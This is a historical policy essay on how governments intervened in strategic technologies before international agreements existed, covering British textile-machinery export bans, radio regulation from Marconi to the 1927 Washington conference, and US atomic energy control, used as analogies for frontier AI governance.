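# When and how national governments intervene in strategic technologies before international governance exists

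## What counts as intervention, a lead and international governance

Governments have often taken over, steered or restricted a powerful technology before rival states agreed any rules for it, though at very different speeds. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Ten months later President Franklin Roosevelt set up a federal committee on uranium, and by December 1942 the US Army was in charge of the whole effort to build an atomic bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. The private sector developed frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to companies and one to universities.

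The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The US government's first payment towards the bomb was $6,000, which reached Columbia University more than a year after the discovery of fission. AI companies are private, but the government now restricts their suppliers' exports, owns part of a chipmaker and has threatened to compel one AI company to supply its technology. Comparing such cases requires consistent definitions of a few terms.

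### Strategic technologies and leads

A strategic technology is one that a government believes could change its military or economic standing against rivals. An older tradition counted only weapons and whatever could become weapons. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) replaced that definition with a formula that multiplies three factors. The first is importance, the asset's economic or military usefulness. The second is externality, the effects on others, good or bad, that the firm or military branch making the decision will neglect if left alone. The third is "nationalization", which measures how far those effects favour one nation over its rivals and does not refer to state ownership.

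Because the factors multiply, a low score on any of them lowers the overall score. Basic medical research is important and benefits many people besides those who pay for it, but it ranks low because it benefits rival nations too. Even nuclear weapons may rank low, because states already take full account of their effects. Ding and Dafoe find three ways for a technology to score high. Its industry may be very hard for latecomers to enter, as with aircraft engines. It may raise productivity across a whole economy, as railways did in the nineteenth century. Or a rival may be able to cut off the supply, as Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, an ingredient of explosives, in the First World War.

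Ding and Dafoe's theory is about what governments should treat as strategic, but a history must cover what governments actually treated that way. These can differ, as in the consistent missteps Ding and Dafoe describe in American efforts to identify strategic assets during the rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. A definition based on what governments believed includes such mistakes. It also allows the same technology to be strategic in one decade and ordinary in another. Many of these technologies are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, and a few are general-purpose, used across much of the economy as electricity is.

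A technological lead is the time or capability by which one country's best developers are ahead of the next country's. The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China 30, while China was ahead in research publications, citations and patents, but these counts do not measure the gap between the two countries' best models. Governments also act on the lead they think they have. Some American policymakers after 1945 expected their nuclear monopoly to last indefinitely (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study), but it ended with the Soviet test of 1949.

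### The range of interventions

An intervention is any state act that changes who may develop, own, sell or use a technology. The main forms are listed below, roughly in order from those that leave most decisions with the developer to those that leave none.

1. Funding and purchasing: the US Defense Department paid for the first research contracts behind the Internet, as Vermeer recounts.
2. Reporting duties: a 2023 executive order required developers of powerful AI models to give the government their safety-test results, a step that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats as the start of closer state control.
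3. Export control, a legal ban or licence requirement on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad: the United States long classed encryption products as munitions and blocked foreign sales of the stronger ones.
4. Secrecy orders: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbade Americans to exchange information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy.
5. Investment vetoes: in 2018 the US Treasury began closer reviews of foreign investment in "critical technologies", reviews that can end with the president blocking a deal.
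6. Equity stakes: in August 2025 the US government announced a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, one of 41 companies in which it holds shares according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.
7. Compelled production: in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, to make the AI company Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes.
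8. Nationalization, the transfer of a private company or project to state ownership and control: the nearest American example among these technologies is again the 1946 act, which gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material.

That last example is an imperfect fit because the state had run the bomb project almost from the beginning, so it had no private bomb-maker to take over. A government that takes over a working industry, by contrast, has to compensate shareholders and deal with contracts, patents and constitutional objections.

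The order is only approximate. One statute can support interventions at several points on the scale, as the Defense Production Act did when it was the legal basis for both the 2023 reporting duty and the 2026 threat. A small shareholding may constrain a firm less than an export ban does, while the "golden share" that Washington took in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions. Governments also move down the scale. The United States handed the Internet's publicly funded backbone to private operators in 1995 and dismantled most of its encryption export controls within a few years of a 1996 report that criticized them. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order in January 2025.

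Soft nationalization is growing state control over private firms through contracts, rules, equity stakes and vetoes, without full ownership. The Cairo Review expects the American version to proceed in stages. The government first learns what the companies are doing, then gains a say over what they release, then brings their models into its military and intelligence work. Seizure would be the most extreme form. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a free-market polemic, uses "soft" more narrowly, for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, which leaves out most of the tools above. Full ownership may matter less than either label implies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government project that monopolised the necessary computing hardware could in practice shut down private training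 of frontier models without taking over any company.

### Agreements among rivals

International governance means rules on a technology that rival states have accepted, with or without inspection. Export rules agreed only among allies do not count. The Missile Technology Control Regime was coordinated export control when it was founded in 1987, because it was an arrangement among the United States and its allies. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 counts as international governance because it bound both the United States and the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, established in 1974, is harder to classify because it is a group of exporters, but the Soviet Union was an early member.

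Rivals can accept a rule without verification, the means of checking that the others comply, provided they have said what the rule is. Recent dealings between the United States and China over AI have not yet produced a clearly defined rule. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, as reported by Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel does not restrict what either government can do with AI. Two months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would be a restriction, but the two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human participation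 is enough. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### What makes a government act, and what a lead does

Two questions run through the cases. One is what makes a government act, and it has at least five rival answers.

A government may act because it has a lead to guard. President Harry Truman thought Americans should be "trustees of this new force", and the 1946 act closed off the knowledge. A government may also act because it fears losing the lead, or never having one. Roosevelt set up his committee after hearing that German scientists might be racing towards a bomb, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an anniversary history. The Trump administration has defended its recent interventions in defence-related industry as part of a race to dominate production, as Bloomberg Government's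 *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports. War may also prompt intervention, and CBS News notes that earlier federal stakes in private companies came mostly in war or crisis. So may a visible danger, such as an AI model that finds software flaws so well that its own developer withholds it from the public. Domestic politics may add pressure too. R Street finds that progressives, conservative populists, security hawks and even AI companies have all proposed some form of state control, presumably for different reasons.

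These answers overlap in practice. Fear of Germany led to a committee and a very small grant. The Army took full control a year after the United States entered the war, which seems to favour war as the explanation, but that was also when the work was ready to move from laboratories to production plants.

Views differ on how a lead affects the timing of an agreement. One view is that the leader will not want to sign, because it would be giving up an advantage. Bessent, in the same interview, called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A second view is that a lead lets the leader set the terms. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive whom the Cairo Review cites, has suggested that the United States use its position to build a global safety mechanism that might include China. A third view is that an agreement requires parity. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in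 AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

The first and third views both predict that an agreement will wait until the lead has shrunk, so they are hard to tell apart by date alone. They differ over which side causes the delay. If a lead removes the wish to sign, the leader should be the one refusing. If agreement is possible only at parity, the leader may offer terms and the follower reject them. This is how Boudreaux and colleagues interpret the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Each case should therefore be judged by who made an offer and who refused it, as well as by when anyone signed.

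### Three dates for every case

Each case below comes with three dates: the first working capability, the first major state intervention, and the first agreement in force among rivals.

A technology's start date is the date someone first made it work, not the date someone showed it was possible. An intervention is major if it takes a decision out of the developers' hands or puts the state in charge of the work. Army control of the atomic bomb project therefore qualifies, but Roosevelt's earlier uranium committee does not. An agreement counts as international governance only once it is in force, because some signed agreements never take effect. States signed a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1996, and it is still not in force.

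The Army took over the bomb project about two and a half years before the first test, so the state was in charge before a weapon existed. With AI, the capability came first and the state is catching up.

The third date depends most on how it is defined. After the first bomb test in 1945, it took 12 years to found the International Atomic Energy Agency, 18 to ban most nuclear tests and 25 to bring the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons into force. The choice among these can make agreement look quick or slow. The comparison uses the first agreement that limits what the rivals themselves may do, which here is the test ban, and mentions weaker or later ones beside it. For AI, the difficulty is with the first date in the sequence. Any single date for its first working capability is a judgement call, because AI is a general-purpose technology that has improved by degrees.

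### The limits of arguing from past cases

The cases are few and mostly American, and we know them because they became famous. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but they interpret more or less the same events, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. She reports warnings from that literature that history offers no counterfactuals and that lessons from the bomb rest on a single case, whose record may be biased.

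The selection of cases adds to the problem. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing the governance of these technologies as a model for AI. That is a sensible reason to study them, but they are a poor basis for estimating a base rate (how often something happened in past cases judged similar), because technologies that officials considered and then left alone seldom get a history written about them. Nobody knows how many there were. A few cases can still disprove a claim about what always happens and show how a particular pressure led to a particular law, but a percentage drawn from them would mean very little.

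*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) asserts that every dual-use technology which materially alters state power has come under government authority "in national security applications". That qualification makes the sweeping claim true almost by definition, because a state that uses a technology in its own armed forces has authority over that use. The dispute is over whether the state also takes control of the commercial side. The Internet is an awkward example here, since the US government paid for much of the early work and then deliberately gave up control of it.

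The scale of interventions is also tilted toward the United States, because its levels come from American law. Beijing can steer AI companies through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance, and the Cairo Review argues that it therefore has less need to seize them. Counting only formal takeovers would understate how much China intervenes.

The cases are also not independent of one another. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. If the US government starts one, it will resemble the Manhattan Project partly because officials knew about the original, so counting it as a second, independent instance of the same pattern would be a mistake.

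## Textile machinery and radio, 1774 to 1927

Textile machinery and radio predate the Manhattan Project, so governments could not have modeled their policies on it. Britain held an early lead in both technologies. It tried for about seventy years to keep its new textile machines at home, then gave up without negotiating with a rival. In radio, it signed an international convention nine years after Guglielmo Marconi founded the leading company. The difference is partly physical, because a foreign transmitter could drown out British signals, while a smuggled spinning frame took customers from British mills but did not stop their machines from working.

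### The ban on machines and mechanics

Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, and in 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a study based on Board of Trade records, lists textile prohibitions going back to 1695. Skilled workers kept leaving to practise their trades abroad despite the existing laws, so in July 1773 The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed a summary of them.

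According to a later summary in The Gazette, anyone who recruited a skilled worker for a foreign country faced a £500 fine and a year in prison, and twice that for a repeat offence. A worker who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost his property in Britain and the right to inherit any. Anyone who exported tools for working wool or silk forfeited the tools and paid £200, and a customs officer who knowingly let them through lost his job. Between 1774 and 1786 Parliament extended these penalties to machines for cotton, linen, iron and steel, and to their parts, models and plans.

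Samuel Slater is the best-known person to have broken these laws. According to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*, he had learned how the machines worked in a Derbyshire mill. In 1789, aged 21, he left England disguised as a farmer. About a year later he had a water-powered mill running in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, for a family firm whose own attempts had all failed.

Historians now doubt the popular story that Slater rebuilt the machines from memory, Atlas Obscura reports, because the firm apparently already owned some machines that did not work, and Slater had frames spinning within two months. If so, the hardware had reached America before him, and the firm needed someone who knew how to make it run. Foreigners also faced obstacles other than the law. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy found that markets and technical limits also determined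 which British methods Philadelphia businessmen adopted, and when.

### Why Parliament gave up

In 1824 Parliament repealed the laws against workers emigrating but put off a decision on machinery. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a select committee chaired by Joseph Hume had reported that May that many able workers had left in spite of the laws, and that no new law was likely to stop a determined one. The committee also thought the laws unjust, since people with capital could leave and take it with them. The laws also kept some emigrants from returning, because they wrongly believed they would be punished at home.

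For the next 19 years, British mechanics could therefore emigrate freely but could not freely export the machines they built. One member of Parliament complained, in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, that machine makers were turning away orders worth £20,000 while their best workers went abroad to make the same goods. Officials eased the problem by licensing exports case by case, but this made new kinds of fraud possible. A licensed exporter could ship a machine in instalments, and customs officers could hardly tell whether the parts matched the licence. Jeremy concludes that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

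William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, moved the repeal of the machinery ban in August 1843. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that the ban was "nugatory" in practice. It covered old, clumsy machines but missed valuable new ones. Smugglers sent machines out in pieces. When customs officers seized a piece and auctioned it, the owner could often buy it back for almost nothing because it was useless to anyone else. In the Lords, Hansard reports, the Earl of Dalhousie quoted a witness who said he could export Edinburgh Castle by such methods.

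It is harder to say whether the ban preserved Britain's lead. Gladstone conceded that Britain had seemed to have a monopoly for some time. Before other countries built their own machines, he said, foreign manufacturers who relied on smuggling paid about 50% more for machinery than British ones. By 1843, they could buy machines of equal quality abroad for 20 to 30% more than the British price. Supporters of the ban put machinery at about 5% of the value of the goods it made, so Gladstone reckoned that repeal would cut a foreign rival's costs by half a percent at most. The ban may have delayed foreign competitors in its early decades, but by the end it gave British manufacturers very little protection.

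The export ban also helped to create a competitor in Belgium, whose machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was a boom year. Much of the evidence that the ban was responsible came from British machine makers, who wanted to sell abroad. Belgian machine makers provide better evidence because they had no interest in helping Gladstone's case. They complained that British machines were displacing theirs wherever London had relaxed the ban.

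The Earl of Stanhope, who opposed repealing the export ban, argued that if machines were already leaving freely, repeal could not bring machine makers the great deal of new business that ministers promised. But smuggling supplied only buyers who would accept the risk and extra cost, and others ordered from Belgium, so repeal could still bring in new business. Stanhope wanted machine makers to report their customers to the authorities instead, but Parliament ended the ban. Britain remained the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth into the twentieth century, which suggests that its lead had not depended mainly on the ban.

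### Marconi's refusals

Marconi, an Italian inventor, set up his company in London in 1897. Its main business was sending messages between ships and the shore, and its stations refused messages from ships that carried other makers' equipment, except in emergencies. Howeth (1963) explains in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that a shipowner who bought a rival set would therefore have had few stations to talk to. An agreement with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, extended the same rule to Lloyd's signal stations.

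The quarrel reached heads of state in early 1902, when a Marconi station refused traffic from a ship with German equipment that was carrying Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, home from the United States. Howeth places the refusal at Nantucket and says the prince was trying to thank President Theodore Roosevelt. Waterbury (1903), in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*, places it off the Isle of Wight. Waterbury, an American delegate at the conference that followed, adds that the station exchanged signals with the ship but broke off on discovering whose equipment it had. If correct, this undercuts Marconi's later claim that different systems could not work together. Balbi, in *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy*, gives other reasons for Marconi's refusal to handle rival traffic. He regarded rival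 sets as copies of his patents and had already promised exclusivity to Lloyd's and the Royal Navy.

Other governments assumed that the Marconi company's policy was Britain's. British firms already dominated undersea telegraph cables, and Balbi writes that Germany, France and the United States saw Marconi's refusals as an attempt to extend that control to radio. An American naval officer reported that the Germans were "wild over the Marconi monopoly". Germany, which also had its own manufacturers to promote, invited other governments to a conference on international rules.

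### Berlin, 1903 and 1906

Nine countries met in Berlin in August 1903 to discuss wireless telegraphy. According to the minutes in Neilson's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, the German chairman said the aims were to prevent any one system from gaining a monopoly and to limit interference between stations. He said no existing system let two stations communicate within range of another pair without disturbing that pair's communication.

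The British delegate, J. C. Lamb, answered that his government had no legal power over messages between the coast and ships beyond territorial waters. Companies had built stations under the existing law, and Parliament would be reluctant to harm them. He was willing to require exchange with warships and ships in distress, but for ordinary traffic he suggested compensating the companies with a surcharge on messages from rival systems. The French delegate replied that the longer governments waited, the more private interests a rule would injure.

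Italy went further than Britain. It had agreed that year to carry commercial traffic only on Marconi's equipment for 14 years, in return for free use of his patents. Luigi Solari, an Italian delegate and naval officer who also came to manage Marconi's business in Italy, proposed that all countries temporarily adopt a single system. He did not say which, but he praised Marconi's results at length. Seven governments signed a protocol requiring coast stations to accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. Britain and Italy attached reservations instead.

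Interference gave every country a reason to want rules, including the one with the best equipment. In an April 1902 letter that Howeth reproduces, the US Navy's Bureau of Equipment explained that a powerful station could block reception for miles around but could not protect its own messages from a rival. Britain had much traffic to lose, because it had the largest merchant fleet and its navy was adopting radio. But interference did not decide the matter in 1903. The protocol required stations to avoid disturbing one another as far as possible, and Britain held back from applying even that mild rule to government stations.

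Britain then removed its own legal obstacle with the Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904, which required anyone who operated a station in the United Kingdom or on a British ship to hold a government licence. Introducing the bill, the postmaster general, Lord Stanley, said the state should control radio in time of danger and should not let a monopoly grow up that it might one day have to buy, as had happened with telephones (Hansard, 1904). The act was to last only two years (Hansard, 1904), though Parliament later extended it. France had intervened sooner and more harshly. Waterbury reports that by 1903 it had confiscated the only station that a private wireless company had built there.

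At the second Berlin conference, in autumn 1906, Britain accepted compulsory exchange from the start. In return, Balbi writes, it asked that governments be allowed to exempt some of their stations. The convention repeated the duty to avoid interference, and its regulations set aside two wavelengths for public traffic with ships. Italy was now isolated. Its delegate accepted the principle but said his government first had to renegotiate its contract with Marconi, who did not loosen it until 1911.

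The treaty also met opposition in Britain. A motion in the Commons in December 1906 expressed apprehension about any commitment "hampering the complete freedom of action of the State" (Hansard, 1906). The following May, at a conference of colonial leaders in London, the Australian prime minister, Alfred Deakin, asked what the empire would gain by joining a union whose other members were so far behind it. He argued that it would be giving up a power for no equal advantage. Sydney Buxton, the British postmaster general, replied that a station was more useful commercially if it could communicate with every ship within range, and not even all British ships carried Marconi sets.

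A select committee backed ratifying the convention in July 1907, apparently by a narrow margin, since one opponent said that a vote from his own side had saved the chairman's report (Hansard, 1907). In February 1908 Buxton told the Commons that Britain had to ratify by the end of March to keep its right to exempt stations (Hansard, 1908). The convention came into force that July.

For radio, the three dates are the mid-1890s for the first working apparatus, 1904 for the first major British intervention, and 1908 for the first agreement in force among rivals. Germany made the offer, which Britain rejected in 1903 and accepted three years later. Deakin's objection suggests that the British lead was still considerable at the time, so this case is poor evidence that rivals must reach parity before they can agree. Britain's concession was also limited, because it gave up a company's right to turn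 customers away but kept the freedom to run exempt stations as it liked.

### London, 1912

The next conference opened in London on 4 June 1912, seven weeks after the sinking of the *Titanic*. Governments had planned it years earlier, but *The International Conference* (1912), an article in Marconi's own magazine, The Marconigraph, observed that discussion of radio's part in accidents at sea had greatly increased public interest. The *Carpathia*, which had picked up the survivors, reportedly followed the old policy during the rescue and refused information to a ship that was offering help but did not use Marconi equipment.

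The convention signed in July extended compulsory exchange to messages between ships, which a separate agreement had covered in 1906. Britain and Italy had declined to sign that agreement. The new convention also required some classes of ship to keep a radio watch. The United States had no monopoly to defend and had voted for compulsory exchange in 1903, but it ratified the Berlin convention only in the spring of 1912, later than Britain. That August Congress passed its first general radio law, which required stations to hold licences and let the president close or take over private stations in wartime.

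### The US Navy and the founding of RCA

The US Navy had wanted such powers for a decade. In 1902 its Bureau of Equipment urged the government to regulate radio before private owners became too entrenched. Two years later the bureau's new chief complained of interference near New York that sometimes seemed malicious, and asked for a law to control or abolish private coastal stations. Howeth, a retired naval captain, is sympathetic to these demands, but he also shows that several government departments got in one another's way by trying to build stations on the same sites. In April 1904 Roosevelt's cabinet agreed that the government should supervise radio in peacetime and have absolute control in war.

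After the United States entered the war in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the private radio stations it needed and allowed it to shut the others. In 1918 the Navy went beyond temporary control and bought the stations and patents of Federal Telegraph, an American company, and most of the coastal stations of Marconi's American subsidiary. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, then asked Congress to make the government's control permanent. Companies and amateur operators objected, as did congressmen who resented that the Navy had bought stations without consulting them. A House committee shelved the bill in January 1919, and private owners got their remaining stations back in 1920. The war gave the Navy the power to take over stations, which it had wanted to do for 15 years and still wanted after the fighting ended.

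After failing to get public ownership, naval officers looked for a private company they could trust. General Electric made the Alexanderson alternator, then among the best transmitters for sending messages across oceans. In early 1919 the company was negotiating to sell many of them to the Marconi companies, which wanted exclusive rights. The officers feared the sale partly for commercial reasons. Bryant (1919), writing on American naval radio, observed that trade followed wherever England extended its communications. In April two officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, persuaded General Electric to break off the sale.

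In October 1919, General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business. Foreigners could hold no more than 20% of its stock, and a government representative could attend its board meetings. No law compelled General Electric to accept these terms. *Inventing American Broadcasting* (Douglas, 1987) dates the rise of military and corporate control over American radio to 1912 to 1919. RCA combined the two in an early, mild form of soft nationalization.

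RCA denied Britain exclusive control of the alternator transmitter, but Britain still gained some access to it. An ocean link needs a station at each end, so RCA soon made traffic agreements with the British Marconi company, and two of the alternators later went to Marconi's station in Wales. By the late 1920s, far cheaper shortwave radio was making the alternators obsolete.

### Washington, 1927

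The 1912 rules were written when radio was mostly used by ships sending Morse code. By the mid-1920s broadcasters, aircraft, amateurs and long-distance services were all competing for frequencies. In 1926 a United States court held that the government could not confine a broadcaster to its assigned frequency. Stations began to change frequency and raise their power as they pleased, until many listeners could hear none of them clearly. In February 1927 Congress created a commission to assign frequencies.

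That autumn about 80 countries met in Washington. The United States, by then a leading radio power, hosted the conference and signed the resulting agreement. Interference is a much better explanation here than it was for Britain in 1903, because it was already disrupting American stations and no domestic law could control foreign transmitters. This was a coordination problem, in which even the strongest party does better if everyone follows the same plan.

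The convention divided the usable frequencies among types of service, such as shipping, aviation and broadcasting. A government could still give any station any frequency, as long as this did not interfere with another country's service. Armed forces remained free to run their own radio installations, but were to follow the rules on distress calls and interference as far as possible. The convention took effect in January 1929.

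## Atomic energy, 1939 to 1970

Wartime control of atomic energy led to government ownership in peacetime, whereas the US Navy had failed to keep radio in government hands after the First World War. The United States also tried to negotiate international control while it alone had the bomb, which makes this the clearest example of how a government bargains from a monopoly.

### From a committee to the Army

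Physicists first took the idea of an atomic bomb to the Army and Navy, which gave them no money, according to the Department of Energy. Roosevelt's uranium committee, which first met in October 1939, gave them very little. *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history by the department, reports that private foundations paid for most of university physicists' work over the next year.

Vannevar Bush, a civilian science administrator, tightened government control. In June 1940, with France about to fall, he got Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes. The new body absorbed the existing uranium committee, removed its military members and gave it more direct access to research money. Bush also kept foreign-born scientists off the uranium committee and blocked further publication of uranium research, so secrecy began two years before the Army took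 over the project.

Bush still lacked evidence that a bomb would be ready in time to matter. In two reviews in mid-1941, the National Academy of Sciences did not predict any immediate use in war. In July he received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rarer and more easily split form of the metal, would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Meanwhile, German scientists had been using a large part of a Berlin institute for uranium research since the spring of 1940.

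On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move quickly but not beyond research and development, and let him consult the Army about construction. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war two months later. Entering the war added money and urgency, but Roosevelt had already decided to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. Evidence that the technology would work and fear of Germany together explain this first acceleration better than the declaration of war does.

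By May 1942 Bush's advisers were considering four ways of producing material for a bomb. They could not tell which would succeed, so they recommended pursuing all four. That required factories, and the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to build them and keep them secret. Bush arranged for the Corps to take over procurement, engineering and the choice of sites. In September Colonel Leslie Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took command of what became the Manhattan Project. Within two days he had secured a site in Tennessee that another officer had hesitated to buy.

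The Army directed the project, but private companies built and ran much of it under contract. Groves appealed to the patriotism of the chemical company DuPont, which took the job for its costs and a fee of one dollar, although its managers thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction on 1 December 1942, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The Chicago scientists were unhappy about giving up their technology to a company. State control here meant that the government took decisions away from the scientists and gave much of the work to industry.

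The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, against an early estimate of about $148 million (Stine, 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). Although it was a huge scientific project, it was a small part of the war effort, taking 0.4% of national output and 1% of federal spending in its most expensive year. The Apollo moon programme later reached the same share of output but 2.2% of federal spending, because the federal budget was larger relative to output during the war.

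Secrecy kept the Manhattan Project hidden from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. Klaus Fuchs, one of the British scientists working on it, was passing information to Moscow. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, backed the publication of an official technical account, the Smyth Report, to justify the expense and set limits on what people could discuss. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

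### The Atomic Energy Acts

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the plants and laboratories. The first bill, which the military backed, would have kept officers closely involved. Scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against the bill, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes, but Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, supported it. Congress instead passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed in August 1946. It transferred the atomic program from the Army to a five-member civilian commission. Late changes to the bill added harsh penalties for spreading secrets, which the scientists had not wanted, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

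The commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered how to make atomic weapons, how to produce fissionable material and how to use it for power. This information was secret unless the commission released it. Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a document is secret, but restricted data, which lawyers later called "born secret", was secret from the moment it came into existence, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone.

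The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off even Britain and Canada, both allies, from American atomic information. Britain had led the early research, then paused its own bomb programme and sent its experts to join the American one as junior partners. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a substantial rift with Britain. The act removed the option of relying on a joint bomb, but it did not cause the British one, because Britain had restarted its programme after Hiroshima, before the act passed. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

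By 1954 the US government wanted a civilian nuclear power industry, but the state monopoly on nuclear material and knowledge prevented one. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies build, own and run reactors under licence, gave them access to some restricted data and allowed more sharing with allies. The government still owned the nuclear fuel and leased it to companies until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964. Weapons remained entirely in state hands. The 1954 act thus partly reversed the country's most complete takeover of a technology after eight years, but only for commercial uses.

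### Three plans for international control

Some American officials had expected the monopoly to be short. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested sharing scientific information under international inspection. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had thought of the bomb as a "master card" for the postwar settlement, but after Hiroshima he and Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson sought international control of future atomic weapons. That account comes from Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), a repost of an essay by the historian James Chace.

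Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped to use the US atomic monopoly as leverage, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he came to support cooperation when he found that the monopoly was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. In Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Its one condition was that the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, on security matters.

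Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, then oversaw the most detailed American plan, which Oppenheimer did much to shape. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would always be looking for what a government was hiding. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any government operating such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no single country could seize most of them if the system collapsed. The plan also relied on "denaturing" fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon, which the report wrongly said was possible.

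Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. On 14 June 1946, he told the UN commission that they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that began with a ban on the bomb.

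| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | International authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | Authority controls dangerous plants; private firms can mine and refine | Governments keep them |
| Early steps | Countries disclose information in stages | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
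| Violations | No stated penalties | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law; veto remains |
| American bombs | United States gives them up at the end, with no fixed date | United States gives them up in stages as controls take effect | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Accounts differ on how much Baruch changed the plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats the removal of the veto over punishment for violations as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe think he made the plan more hawkish and friendlier to business in several ways. They consider the early survey most important, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the United States could then have withdrawn.

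The veto probably mattered less than its prominence in the argument suggested. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and no veto could stop other countries from making that threat. Baruch left himself little room to compromise by presenting the issue to the American public as essential.

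### The vote and the Soviet test

Both governments kept working on bombs during the talks. The United States exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan at the UN as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might get atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else".

Soviet cables that the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had warned that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The proposal kept the veto, so the Soviet Union could still have blocked action against itself.

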